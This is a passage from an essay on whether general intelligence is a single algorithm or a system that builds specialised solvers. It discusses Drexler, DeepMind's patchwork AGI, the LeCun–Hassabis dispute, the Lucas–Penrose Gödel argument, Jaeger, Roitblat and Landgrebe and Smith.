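Their main argument for specialisation is that resources are limited. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use it on a few tasks or spread it over many, and as the number of tasks grows without limit, the average share for each approaches zero. They find the same trade-off in biology, where a species that copes with many environments is rarely the best suited to any of them. In machine learning, training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the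 network). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made its large gains with training and a design aimed at that one problem. They argue that tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be left to separate AI systems.

In their view, this doesn't contradict Sutton's bitter lesson. As computers grow more powerful, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

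The calculation about energy assumes that every task needs its own share. If tasks have something in common, learning one reduces the energy needed to learn the next, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that this sometimes happens. Current language models also seem to conflict with the slogan about laundry, because the same model can solve research-level physics problems, write software and answer everyday questions. A possible answer is that these models are specialised on the inside, since the paper counts a broad model as specialised if it sends different queries to different subsets of its parameters. That may well describe some models correctly, but if any successful general system can be classed as a team of specialists, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

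Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They propose this goal as a replacement for generality, and would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. A checklist of skills would never be complete, and a system's score on it wouldn't show how well the system would handle a skill not yet on the list.

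Learning speed seems a better measure than a checklist, but it is easy to misread on its own. A system that contained a chess engine would "learn" chess at once, and one with a thousand times more chips might learn faster without learning any better. Chollet tries to deal with this by including in his definition what the system already knew and how much experience it needed. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't say who decides which tasks are useful, although the answer determines how wide a range the system needs.

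### What LeCun and Hassabis disagree about

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about how broad human intelligence is. LeCun complained on a podcast that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Hassabis conceded part of LeCun's point. According to The Decoder, he accepted that the no free lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But his claim was about what a brain could learn in principle. He regards brains and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, but Hassabis found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all,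 along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered that it is far from obvious that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Their main reply was that real people have limited memory, time and attention. A small calculation shows how tight these limits are. A detector with ten yes-or-no inputs can receive 1,024 different patterns, and there are 2^1024 ways to sort those patterns into two groups, a number with 309 digits. No brain or computer could learn more than a negligible fraction of them.

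But nearly all of them are lists with no regularity, which nobody would have a reason to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks from their own goal. So we can conclude from the huge number that people are not universal learners in practice, which Hassabis had already granted, but not what share of the useful ones they can learn.

Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Both sides accept that people are somewhat specialised and can learn many things evolution never prepared them for. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reported that LeCun told an audience in India in February 2026 that people are "extremely specialised" and that adaptability is the hallmark of true intelligence. By May he was defining intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity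 in the foothills of the singularity* (2026). Hassabis could accept both statements. In the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, one commenter pointed out that LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most people would call AGI. Another thought that humans are general because they can learn "anything not everything".

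LeCun and Hassabis do disagree about how wide a range of tasks people can learn. LeCun's claim that people can't see their own blind spots is difficult to test by asking them, but comparisons with computers have already revealed some, such as difficulty planning the best route between many places. Hassabis can point to everything people have learned to do since they stopped hunting and gathering. Better evidence would come from measuring how fast people learn as tasks become less like anything their ancestors did. If learning almost stopped on tasks only slightly unlike those, LeCun would be right that the range is narrow, as well as about the word "general".

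Even then, adaptation may depend on a general way of learning. If a system has to pick up tasks that nobody has thought of, its designers can't supply a separate learning method for each one. Goldfeder and colleagues write that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires the ability to learn "generic knowledge". They recommend self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting one part of its data from the rest, such as a missing word from the words around it. This also works for images and any other data with some internal structure, so it comes close to being a general learning method that can produce specialists. The researchers don't expect one architecture to be enough, and they describe the brain as "a system of systems". An adaptable machine might therefore combine several learning methods, but each would still have to work on many tasks its designers had never listed.

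## The case for a system that builds its own specialised solvers

Nobody can give a machine a solver in advance for every task people will ever want done. Instead, the machine could make a solver when a new kind of task comes up. On this view, a mind or a machine is general because it can build specialised solvers, which then do most of the problem-solving.

Suppose a bakery chain asks such a system how many loaves each shop should bake tomorrow, and the system has never forecast sales before. It would go through roughly six steps.

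1. It compares the request with the solvers it already has. The nearest are a weather forecaster and a route planner, and neither predicts sales, so this is a new class of problem.
2. It specifies the solver: what goes in (past sales, the day of the week, the weather), what comes out (a number of loaves) and what counts as a good answer. If each missed sale costs the shop €1 and each unsold loaf costs 40 cents, the shop should bake enough to meet demand on about five days in seven. A solver that aimed at average demand would leave it short about half the time.
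3. It builds the solver, here by fitting a model to two years of sales records.
4. It tests the model on three more months of records that it left out of the training, and compares it with a simple rule, such as baking whatever sold on the same day last week.
5. It keeps the solver, with a note of what it is for, so that a later request from a florist doesn't have to start from nothing.
6. It combines the solver with others. The weather forecaster supplies one of its inputs, and the route planner uses its output to load the vans.

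Building takes time, so it usually pays only when similar problems keep coming. Suppose a solver takes B hours to build and then needs s hours for each problem, while a slower general method needs g hours. Building saves time once the number of problems is greater than

B / (g − s)

If building a specialised solver takes 100 hours (B), and each problem takes one hour with the general method (g) and one second with the specialised solver (s), building the solver saves time after just over 100 problems. For a problem that comes up only once, the slow general method is better, if one exists, so it makes sense for a system to keep one as well.

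Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, divides the work in much the same way. General intelligence looks for any solution that is good enough, and builds an efficient narrow one if the task calls for it. For example, someone learning a new movement has to concentrate at first, but can do it without thinking after many repetitions. Torres Montoya also imagines two machines, one of which detects which environment it is in and looks up the best solution in a list somebody has already stored. The other has no stored solutions, so it generates candidates and tests them. The first performs better in every environment on the list, but Torres Montoya calls only the second intelligent, because it can deal with conditions that match nothing it already knows.

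### Two hypotheses

DragonGod's post *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* frames the disagreement as one between two hypotheses. According to the compact hypothesis, some algorithms without specialised parts can efficiently handle the kinds of problem that occur in the real world. According to the ensemble hypothesis, such algorithms are extremely slow, not universal in the way that matters, or nonexistent, so efficient general problem solving comes from combining many narrow optimisers, each of which searches for good solutions in one field. DragonGod treats the two as opposite ends of a range and expects the truth to lie near one of them.

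If the compact hypothesis is true, progress in AI means finding better versions of one algorithm, while if the ensemble hypothesis is true, researchers should look for better ways to generate narrow optimisers, choose among them and merge their results. DragonGod leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of how the human brain seems to work, and suggests that people's general ability is just a procedure for generating narrow optimisers for individual tasks. DragonGod didn't take a fixed collection of narrow optimisers seriously as a model, because there are too many possible kinds of problem to prepare for. A reader also asked of this model what does the learning if intelligence is only a set of specialists.

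DragonGod also argued that the answer depends on how regular the world is. The more structure there is to exploit, the better a single method should do. gjm, whose reply distinguished the three designs, wasn't convinced. Possible solutions can be pictured as places on a map, with better solutions higher up. One map shows a single broad hill covered in small bumps. The bumps are random, so there isn't much structure to exploit, but a simple method that finds the hill does about as well as anything can. Another map shows a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes. It has a lot of structure, but a searcher can exploit it only by learning where each spike is and dealing with it separately. gjm suspected that the real world has simple principles that work out differently in different places, and that the best approach may be a general way of learning specialised optimisers.

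This picture makes the view plausible, but it isn't evidence that the world is like the plain. Chess and bread sales certainly need different knowledge, but it's harder to tell whether they also need different methods.

### How much has to be there at the start

In 2014, two participants in an online discussion disagreed about what an AGI would have to contain. One of them, who was designing such a system, thought it didn't need to start out good at any particular task, as long as it could become good at it with suitable data and computing power. It would first work out how to approach the task, and might then change itself or write a narrow AI program to do it.

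The other replied that an AGI must by definition perform well on a wide variety of tasks, and doubted that anybody could achieve this without combining many specialised modules. Methods meant to learn anything looked interesting on paper, but nobody knew how well they could handle real problems without some specialisation. The sceptic also expected that machines would need at least 20 years to write code as well as a human programmer. Language models now write software routinely, so this practical objection is much weaker, but it is still reasonable to doubt that AGI can be built without specialised modules.

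The designer answered it with an exercise in which you draw a diagram of a complete human-level AI, with all its specialised parts and the connections between them. For each part, you ask whether the remaining parts could rebuild it if they had the necessary data and computing power. If they could, you delete it; otherwise, you replace it with the weakest version that would still let the system rebuild the rest. You continue until nothing more can be removed.

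Suppose the diagram contains a speech recogniser, a planner and a learner. The learner could rebuild the speech recogniser from recordings and transcripts, so the speech recogniser can be removed. If the learner and the planner could each rebuild the other, only one of them can be removed, and the result depends on which is considered first. To address this problem, the designer recommended repeating the exercise from several starting diagrams.

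The designer's own answer kept about a dozen general methods for finding patterns in data, each with different strengths. It also had an architecture to link them, an internal language that could represent almost anything, and some basic scaffolding, but no language module. The system would be very slow at first and, like an infant, would spend much of its time going over its memories and improving its own processes.

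This is a useful way to think about the question, but every step relies on a guess about what the remaining parts could do. The condition about computing power also matters a lot, because the smallest possible starting system depends on how long we are willing to wait. With unlimited time, a short program that tried every possible program could rebuild anything, so we could remove everything except that blind search. Far more parts would have to stay if the rebuilding had to finish within a few months.

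### Separating the developer from the product

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest account of this view. Like Chollet, Drexler begins by separating learning ability from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning well and an expert intelligent for performing well. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, we would still consider the scientist intelligent. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance by training a program and then releasing a version that doesn't change while people use it.

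Drexler sees general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He thinks of AI systems as providing services, such as translating a document or steering a car, and a set of services becomes general when it includes developing new services. The system that develops them doesn't have to modify itself. For example, a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from its own journeys, because thousands of cars can send their records to one centre, which trains a better driving system, tests it and sends the new version to the whole fleet.

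Drexler describes developing a capability as ordinary engineering, in which developers define what a system should do, design and implement it, test it, put it to use, collect feedback and upgrade it. The traditional picture of AGI puts all this inside a single agent that keeps rewriting itself. Drexler's design divides the same functions among separate components that people can inspect, and it keeps the system that does the development separate from the systems it produces. He argues that putting everything inside one agent hides the complexity without reducing it.

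If Drexler is right, no car in the fleet is generally intelligent, and the program that trains the cars may not be either. The whole arrangement is general, and he calls it "a pool of functionality". But an ordinary AI company with good engineers is already general in this sense, because its staff can develop a program for almost anything. The arrangement counts as general *artificial* intelligence only to the extent that machines have taken over the engineers' work.

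The separation also helps answer an argument against today's models. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) defines general intelligence as "work on command" and argues that a trained model cannot meet this definition once its developers have deployed it. That may be true of the model alone, but a model whose parameters never change could still write and train other programs, and the system as a whole would keep gaining abilities.

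Drexler had expected different systems to provide different services, and didn't foresee that a single language model would be able to translate, summarise and write code. He has since accepted that this weakens his argument about complexity, though he doesn't think it is decisive. In his *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), large general models would interpret requests, keep track of the context and hand detailed work to smaller specialists, coordinating abilities they don't have themselves.

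He supports this by calculating how the computation needed to train a model grows with the model's size. That computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, and developers get the best results when they increase both in proportion. It therefore grows with the square of the model's size.

| Models trained for the same cost | Parameters in each | Parameters in total |
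|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion |

So 10,000 small models could hold up to a hundred times as much information as the large one. This is an upper limit, because every small model would have to learn the same basics, such as English grammar. Each would train on a hundredth as much text as the large model, so together they would need a hundred times as much unless they shared text, which would make their knowledge overlap.

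Drexler points out that the calculation also leaves out human work. People have to decide which specialists are worth training, collect their data, judge their answers and make them work together. He thinks this work explains why the field has relied on large general models, and he expects AI assistants to reduce it. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he still describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". He compares the design to the organisations that send spacecraft to the Moon, where no one person understands everything.

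### Generality spread across many agents

Organisations like these have managers, but AI systems might coordinate partly without one. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then summarises the results.

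In this example, agents combine existing solvers, which a fixed collection with a good coordinator could also do. If none of them could read a scanned balance sheet in Japanese, the group would be stuck until somebody supplied an agent that could. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic demand to produce such agents. The largest models cost too much for most tasks, so cheaper specialists should appear wherever they are needed, as firms do in a market. The market as a whole would then be able to build new solvers.

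Goldfeder and colleagues also favour teams of specialists, but they want engineers to design the coordination. Tomašev and colleagues suggest it could arise without a plan. Agents could find one another through public directories, ask for help directly or buy the skills they lack. Common standards for communication between agents may therefore matter as much as the agents' skills. A network could improve gradually as it gains members, or suddenly if somebody introduces a better coordinator. Some members might be people, and Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if those people did only narrow jobs while the AI agents set the objectives.

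A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that regularly solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of mental abilities. They also propose measuring how quickly new collaborations between agents produce new kinds of ability. This second measure comes closer to showing whether the network can build solvers, since a large fixed collection of agents might pass the first test.

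### Does the builder have to be a general algorithm?

Whatever builds the solvers has to handle problems that nobody foresaw. If one builder can do this for every kind of problem, that builder seems to be the general algorithm that the view was supposed to replace.

Supporters can hold that the builder is general but not very good at solving problems directly. Torres Montoya argues that a general system can beat a narrow one at its own task only by creating a better narrow one. Evolution is the extreme case, since it does not plan journeys or prove theorems but produced animals that do. *AI-GAs* (2019) uses this example to argue that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence. According to the paper, most researchers try to discover the parts of a mind one by one and assume that somebody will later work out how to combine them. It proposes instead an "AI-generating algorithm" that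 learns how to design networks, learns how they should learn, and generates the environments in which to train them. The paper argues that this approach may be faster.

Evolution took billions of years, though, and used vast numbers of organisms. It shows that a simple builder can work, but not that one can work fast enough to be useful. If a fast one exists, people who hope to discover a single general algorithm would be right, but the algorithm might look disappointing at first because it would play chess badly until it had built a specialised chess player.

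Another possibility is that each builder covers only some families of problems. *Dominion* (2010) describes a program that builds solvers for constraint problems, such as drawing up a school timetable, where the aim is to find values that satisfy a list of restrictions. One part of the program produces a specification, and another writes a solver to match it, with refinements such as storing numbers in a smaller format when the values allow. The second part doesn't guarantee that its solver will work or be faster than a general one, because both depend on the specification. The program builds only constraint solvers, so it would not help with recognising faces.

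A system may not need to build specialised solvers within a single family of problems if one general solver can come close to their speed. Geffner gives the example of programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. Such a program has to accept any formula in the standard format, whether it describes a computer chip or a seating plan. The challenge is to make it exploit each problem's structure well enough to run almost as fast as a solver specialised for that domain.

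When a problem lies outside its families, a limited builder also needs help, perhaps from a second builder, which may need help from a third, and so on. Drexler argues that this regress is "loopy, not infinite". AI development consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training methods, benchmarks and chips, and none requires universal competence. A service that improves training methods can help produce a better chip designer, whose chips then speed up the work on training methods. Many compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, are built in a similar loop, because each version can translate the source code of the next. But somebody had to produce the first compiler another way, and people likewise have to supply the first AI builders.

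On Drexler's account, then, the builder is itself a collection. The objection depends on the assumption that if every problem has a builder that can handle it, one builder must be able to handle them all. That doesn't follow, just as having a key for every lock doesn't mean there is a master key. A critic can reply that a ring with all the keys on it, together with a way of choosing among them, does the job of a master key. This is true in the sense that any collection of programs is one large program. DragonGod avoids the difficulty by defining "compact" as having no distinct specialised parts, whatever the program's length. AIXI, which considers every computable model of its world, isn't compact by this definition, although its description is short.

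The coordinator that chooses the solver could still turn out to be the general algorithm. It can be simple if solvers are easy to test. With a dozen building methods, it could use each one to build a solver from some of the bakery's records, then keep the solver that did best on the months it had left out. This would take about twelve times as much work as knowing the right method in advance, which is often practical. The task would be much harder if nobody could check the answers for years, as with a forecast of the climate in 2060. The coordinator would then have to work out which method suited the problem without any test results, which looks much more like general intelligence.

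### What would tell the possibilities apart

DragonGod argued that a better builder of specialised solvers would mostly help a system learn new fields faster, without making it more accurate in the ones it already knew, whereas a better universal solver would do both.

| Design | After somebody improves its main method | On an unfamiliar family of problems |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm that solves everything directly | Existing skills improve in every field | Performs well from the start |
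| One general builder | New skills come faster in every field | Performs badly, then well |
| One builder limited to some families | New skills come faster in those families | Keeps performing badly |
| Several builders | New skills come faster where the system uses the improved builder | Performs badly, then well if one of the builders suits the problem |

Researchers could test whether a system has one general builder of solvers or several by counting how many examples it needs to reach a set standard in fields such as games, sales forecasting, image recognition and software repair. They would then improve the way it builds solvers, using only games to guide the improvement, and count again. If the number of examples halves in every field, the system probably has one general builder. If it halves only for games, either the system has several builders or the change only improved how it learns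 games. Researchers would need to try several different improvements to tell which of these two explanations is right.

gjm noted that improving whatever all the solvers run on would help all of them. A faster chip, for instance, speeds up every design, so the comparison has to keep computing power the same. A better builder could also go back and rebuild the old solvers. Existing skills would then rise in every field, and the system would look like a single algorithm that solves everything directly. Researchers would have to measure the old skills before any rebuilding took place.

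Observations of ordinary practice are less informative. One commenter pointed out that people who practise one thing don't usually get better at unrelated things. This is some evidence against a single method that improves with use, but it shows little about the builder, because practising chess mostly improves a chess solver. A more useful test would be whether people who have learned many different skills pick up the next one faster.

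The hardest part of the test for current AI models may be finding a family of problems that is really new to them. A model trained on much of the internet has trained on at least a little of almost everything, so when it does well on a supposedly new task, it may be using a solver it already had.

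## Whether human general intelligence is something a machine could have

All the designs described so far would run on a computer, but some critics think no computer program could have the kind of general intelligence that people have.

These critics mean different things by "could not". Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts their objections into five kinds using the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can do and how long they take. The taxonomy is about whether language models could produce language as well as people do, but most of it applies to other programs too.

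| Objection | What it means for language models | An argument of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Not computable | No program at all could produce human-level language | Gödel's theorem limits every program |
| Too slow | A program could do it, but would take impossibly long | Thinking requires working out what each change affects, which takes too many steps |
| Not learnable | A fast program exists, but a model can't learn it from a realistic amount of data | Text alone doesn't teach a model how the world works |
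| Not representable | No setting of the model's parameters would do it | Language models resemble older programs that predict a word from the few before it |
| Not computation | Producing language isn't a computational process in the first place | Nobody can learn meaning from text without any contact with the world |

Each objection needs different evidence. For example, a program that looks only at the last few words can't represent human-level language, since it can't add two numbers of arbitrary length. But this counts against language models only if they share that limit. Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many objections come down to learnability, including some that sound more sweeping. The Ingenia theorem, a claimed proof that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data, is a learnability objection. Even the objections Guerzhoy could state precisely are far from proofs, usually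 because scientists know too little about human thinking, or because a result about the hardest cases of a problem may not hold for typical ones.

### The case that a machine could

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each gave a precise definition of calculation, and the two definitions were later shown to be equivalent. Turing's version is an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. One such machine can do the work of any other if somebody writes the other machine's table on its tape. The Church–Turing thesis is that a machine of this kind can carry out any calculation a person could do by following rules.

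This thesis was about what people can calculate with pencil and paper. Deutsch bases his case for AGI on the universality of computation, which extends the thesis to physical objects by holding that a computer can simulate them. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) requires the simulation to be perfect. Turing's machine works in separate steps, so it can't perfectly simulate classical physics, in which quantities vary continuously. Deutsch therefore described a quantum version of the machine. Simulating a brain may not require such precision. People can still think after a cup of coffee or a bad night's sleep, so a simulation with very small errors would probably think too.

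The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), builds on the idea that a computer could copy a brain. The short entry *Emulation argument for human level AI* gives the argument in four steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI (here meaning AI at the human level).
4. So unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

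According to the same entry, the most debated assumption is that either an emulated brain would be conscious or human intelligence is possible without consciousness.

A second argument starts from evolution and doesn't depend on copying a brain. Natural selection produced general intelligence without understanding it, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. Some people object that the task is too slow or too hard to learn, usually relying on an unproved assumption called P ≠ NP. Roughly, this means that for some problems finding a solution takes far longer than checking one, as seems to be the case with very large sudoku puzzles. Guerzhoy replies that the Earth is a physical system and it produced beings that talk. If P ≠ NP makes it impossible to produce such beings in a reasonable time, then either the assumption is false or human language was an almost impossibly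 lucky accident.

We can't entirely rule out that evolution produced human intelligence by luck, because nobody would be around to ask the question on a planet where it hadn't. Evolution also had billions of years, which a laboratory doesn't. Someone who thinks the brain does something other than computation can still accept this whole argument, since evolution might have produced the non-computational process too.

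Emulation would reproduce the human process, whereas the argument from evolution only gives a reason to expect that some process can get similar results. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes this distinction. Two programs can get the same results by different processes. One might alphabetise a list of names by swapping neighbours until nothing is out of place, and the other by sorting each half and merging the halves. AGI needs to match only the results of the human process, so an objection about that process counts against AGI only if no other process could get them.

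### Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher John Lucas (1961) argued that Gödel's 1931 theorem proves that minds are not machines. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* recounts that the physicist Roger Penrose revived and popularised the argument in the 1990s. The argument has five steps.

1. A machine has a definite set of rules and starting assumptions. Whatever it can produce as true therefore corresponds to a theorem in a formal system, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements.
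2. Suppose the system can do simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write a formula in the system that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system".
3. If the system could prove this formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove it. But that is exactly what the formula states, so the formula is true.
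4. The machine can't produce the formula as true, but a person who has followed the reasoning can see that it is.
5. The person can therefore do something the machine can't. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Giving the machine the missing formula as an axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the new machine corresponds to a new system with an unprovable formula of its own. A machine that keeps adding such formulas forever has the same problem, since it must add them by some finite rule, and Gödel's method also works on the system with that rule. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first put forward one definite machine, and he then looks for something it can't do.

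The usual reply is that people can't do what step 4 requires. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the formula is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To go further, the person has to know that the system is consistent. If the machine is a model of their own mind, this means knowing that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Nobody has shown both that human reasoning is consistent and that people can know it is. Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem wouldn't apply to them.

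Lucas answers that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy. An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, but people won't assert just anything, and when they notice a contradiction they drop one of the conflicting claims. He thinks a mind can therefore reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds.

This is good evidence that people try to be consistent, but Lucas's argument requires that they succeed. He mentions naive set theory, which was deeply rooted in common sense but turned out to contain a contradiction. A mathematician who applied his argument to that theory before the contradiction was found would have wrongly concluded that its Gödel formula was true. An inconsistent system can prove every formula, including its Gödel formula, which is true only if the system cannot prove it.

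A machine could also form mathematical beliefs as informally as people do. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* points out that if a computer can model a mathematician's brain, the steps in the model need not resemble a formal proof. A language model that explains in English why a Gödel formula is true isn't deriving it from the axioms of arithmetic. If the language model sometimes contradicts itself, as people do, Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what it can assert.

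The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if Lucas were right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a person. But the gap could be very small. Lucas expects machines to do better than people in many ways, and calls the question they can't answer niggling and even trivial. A system with that one gap would still count as AGI on most definitions. Lucas also denies only that the mind is a machine, not that people could build a mind. He allows that a very complicated system of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own, although he would then refuse to call it a machine.

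Penrose rejects a different premise. As Guerzhoy describes his view, thinking may well be a kind of computation, but one that a Turing machine can't carry out. If so, ordinary computers can't simulate everything in nature. Engineers might still be able to build a device that used the same physics as the brain. A quantum computer like the one Deutsch described wouldn't be enough, because it can compute only what an ordinary computer could compute given enough time.

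### Organisms and their goals

A parent on a train with a crying child first has to work out whether the problem is hunger, noise, a lost toy or something else. A chess program doesn't have to work out what its problem is, because somebody has already defined the board, the legal moves and what counts as winning. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) describe organisms as living in a "large world", where endless things might matter and few problems come already defined. They argue that an algorithm exists in a "small world", within a frame that somebody else has supplied.

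Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm could find out for itself what is relevant in a large world. It would have to search through possible features of the situation, so something would first have to decide which features to include. If another search made that decision, it would need its own list, and so on without end. Designers can't supply a complete list in advance either, because no property is common to all relevant things. A shoelace is irrelevant to a parent until their child trips over it. Organisms do find what is relevant, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms must do it by something other than computation.

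Their own explanation starts from the fact that organisms have goals. A cell has to keep making its own parts or it will die. Its enzymes help build proteins and a membrane, which maintain the conditions the enzymes need to work. Staying alive is therefore a goal that nobody gave the cell, and sugar matters to a bacterium because of that goal. A program, by contrast, gets its goals from designers or users. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that computers keep software separate from hardware, so one machine can run many programs. A cell can't separate them, because the molecules that read its genes are themselves products of those genes.

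They reject the premise that computers can completely simulate every physical process. They point out that Church and Turing were describing a person who calculates by rote, and argue that it is a mistake to treat that description as a theory of the brain or of nature. They accept that software can imitate how organisms find what is relevant, but think the imitation will always leave something out. In Guerzhoy's scheme, this is the objection that thinking isn't computation at all.

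The endless regress is a problem for a program that has to work out what matters from nothing, but organisms don't start from nothing either. Jaeger writes that a bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins because it has evolved mechanisms for doing so. Natural selection supplied those mechanisms, and designers or training could give a program a starting sense of what matters in much the same way. That sense would be incomplete, but so is that of people, who sometimes fail to notice a cyclist while driving.

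Jaeger could reply that the program would still serve somebody else's goals. That may be true, but it's hard to see why that should limit what the program can do. Suppose a company tells an AI system only that customers find its website slow. The system has to decide what to measure, and whether to look for the cause in the code, the images or the customers' phones. The company can judge how well the system does this without settling where the system's goals came from.

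Jaeger accepts that algorithms already outperform people at many well-defined tasks, such as chess, complicated scheduling and mathematical proofs with many steps. But he predicts that they will be unable to compete when a problem is ambiguous, the information is misleading or the solver has to change its frame of reference. Researchers can test this prediction, and it would be wrong if AI systems came to handle such problems as well as people do.

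His other claim, that any such success would be "mere mimicry", is about the process behind the success, so no performance could refute it. The claim also depends on his definition of general intelligence, which lists setting one's own goals among seven characteristics. A system that could do any job a person can do, but only on request, would not meet that definition, though it would meet most other researchers' definitions of AGI.

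Jaeger thinks some kinds of artificial life may be possible. He accepts that simple programs can imitate some of the ways a living thing produces itself, though he believes such a simulation would remain incomplete. He predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, they will do it in a biological laboratory.

### Who decides what the problem is

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat also thinks machines lack the ability to frame problems, but he doesn't think this is permanent. His *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, adapted from his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, distinguishes path problems from insight problems. In a path problem, the solver knows the starting point, the goal and the permitted moves, and can usually tell whether it is getting closer. In an insight problem, the solver has to find a new way of representing the situation, and may seem to make no progress until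 the answer suddenly becomes obvious.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, illustrates this with a draughtboard. The board has 64 squares, half red and half black, and 32 dominoes will cover it if each covers two squares. If we cut off two opposite corners, both red, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

A person would not get far by trying one arrangement after another, because there are over 12 million ways to cover even the complete board. A person can solve the puzzle by thinking about colours instead. Every domino covers one red square and one black one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The damaged board has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so the dominoes cannot cover it. The same reasoning works at once for a much larger board, while a program that tries arrangements has to start again.

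Roitblat thinks current AI systems only search through representations that people have given them. He told TechTalks, in an email that VentureBeat quotes, that every machine learning system consists of a representation, a way of measuring success and a way of updating, and that nobody has a method for machines to generate these themselves. In the 2025 paper he lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the number of layers and the prompt, and only one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of its parameters.

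His argument is a particular challenge to systems that build their own solvers. The system that forecast the bakery's sales, for instance, had to decide which information to use and what counts as a good forecast. Roitblat thinks people have always made these choices. If people always have to make them, the system can't be general on its own.

People design the network, but the design doesn't settle how the network will represent a particular problem. A language model with fixed parameters can describe the draughtboard as a list of positions, then as a count of colours, and reason from either description. Evolution supplied the architecture of people's brains, and parents and teachers provided much of the training. If outside help of this kind ruled out general intelligence, it would rule it out in people too.

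Roitblat predicted that language models would be able to report insights already published by people, but not to solve an insight problem with no known answer. The open mathematical problems that AI models solved in 2026 are strong evidence against this. He could still reply that people usually chose those problems and recognised that they were worth solving, two tasks that are also on his list. This objection is narrower, and it weakens as AI systems choose more of their own problems.

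He also warns that a correct answer doesn't show how a system reached it. A program might have tried every arrangement of dominoes, counted the colours or memorised the solution. Researchers can narrow down the method by changing the problem. On a much larger board, a program that tries every arrangement will slow down enormously. If they remove one red corner and one black one instead, a program that has only memorised the original answer will get the answer wrong, because dominoes can now cover the board.

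Roitblat objects to the belief that current methods are enough for general intelligence, but he doesn't reject any premise of Chalmers's argument. He writes that general intelligence "may be achievable" and that it needs inventions that nobody has made yet and that are hard to predict.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) compares building it to building a perpetual motion machine. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) has the same core argument, which Rapaport reconstructs roughly as follows. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. An emulation needs a mathematical model that can predict how the brain behaves. But the brain is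 a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems well enough to make such predictions, so nobody can build AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean something like the weather or the stock market. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists their seven features of such systems. One is chaos, where a tiny difference at the start leads to a large difference later. The parts can also change what they do, new parts can appear while old ones vanish, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings shifts. A model based on past observations may therefore stop working as the system changes.

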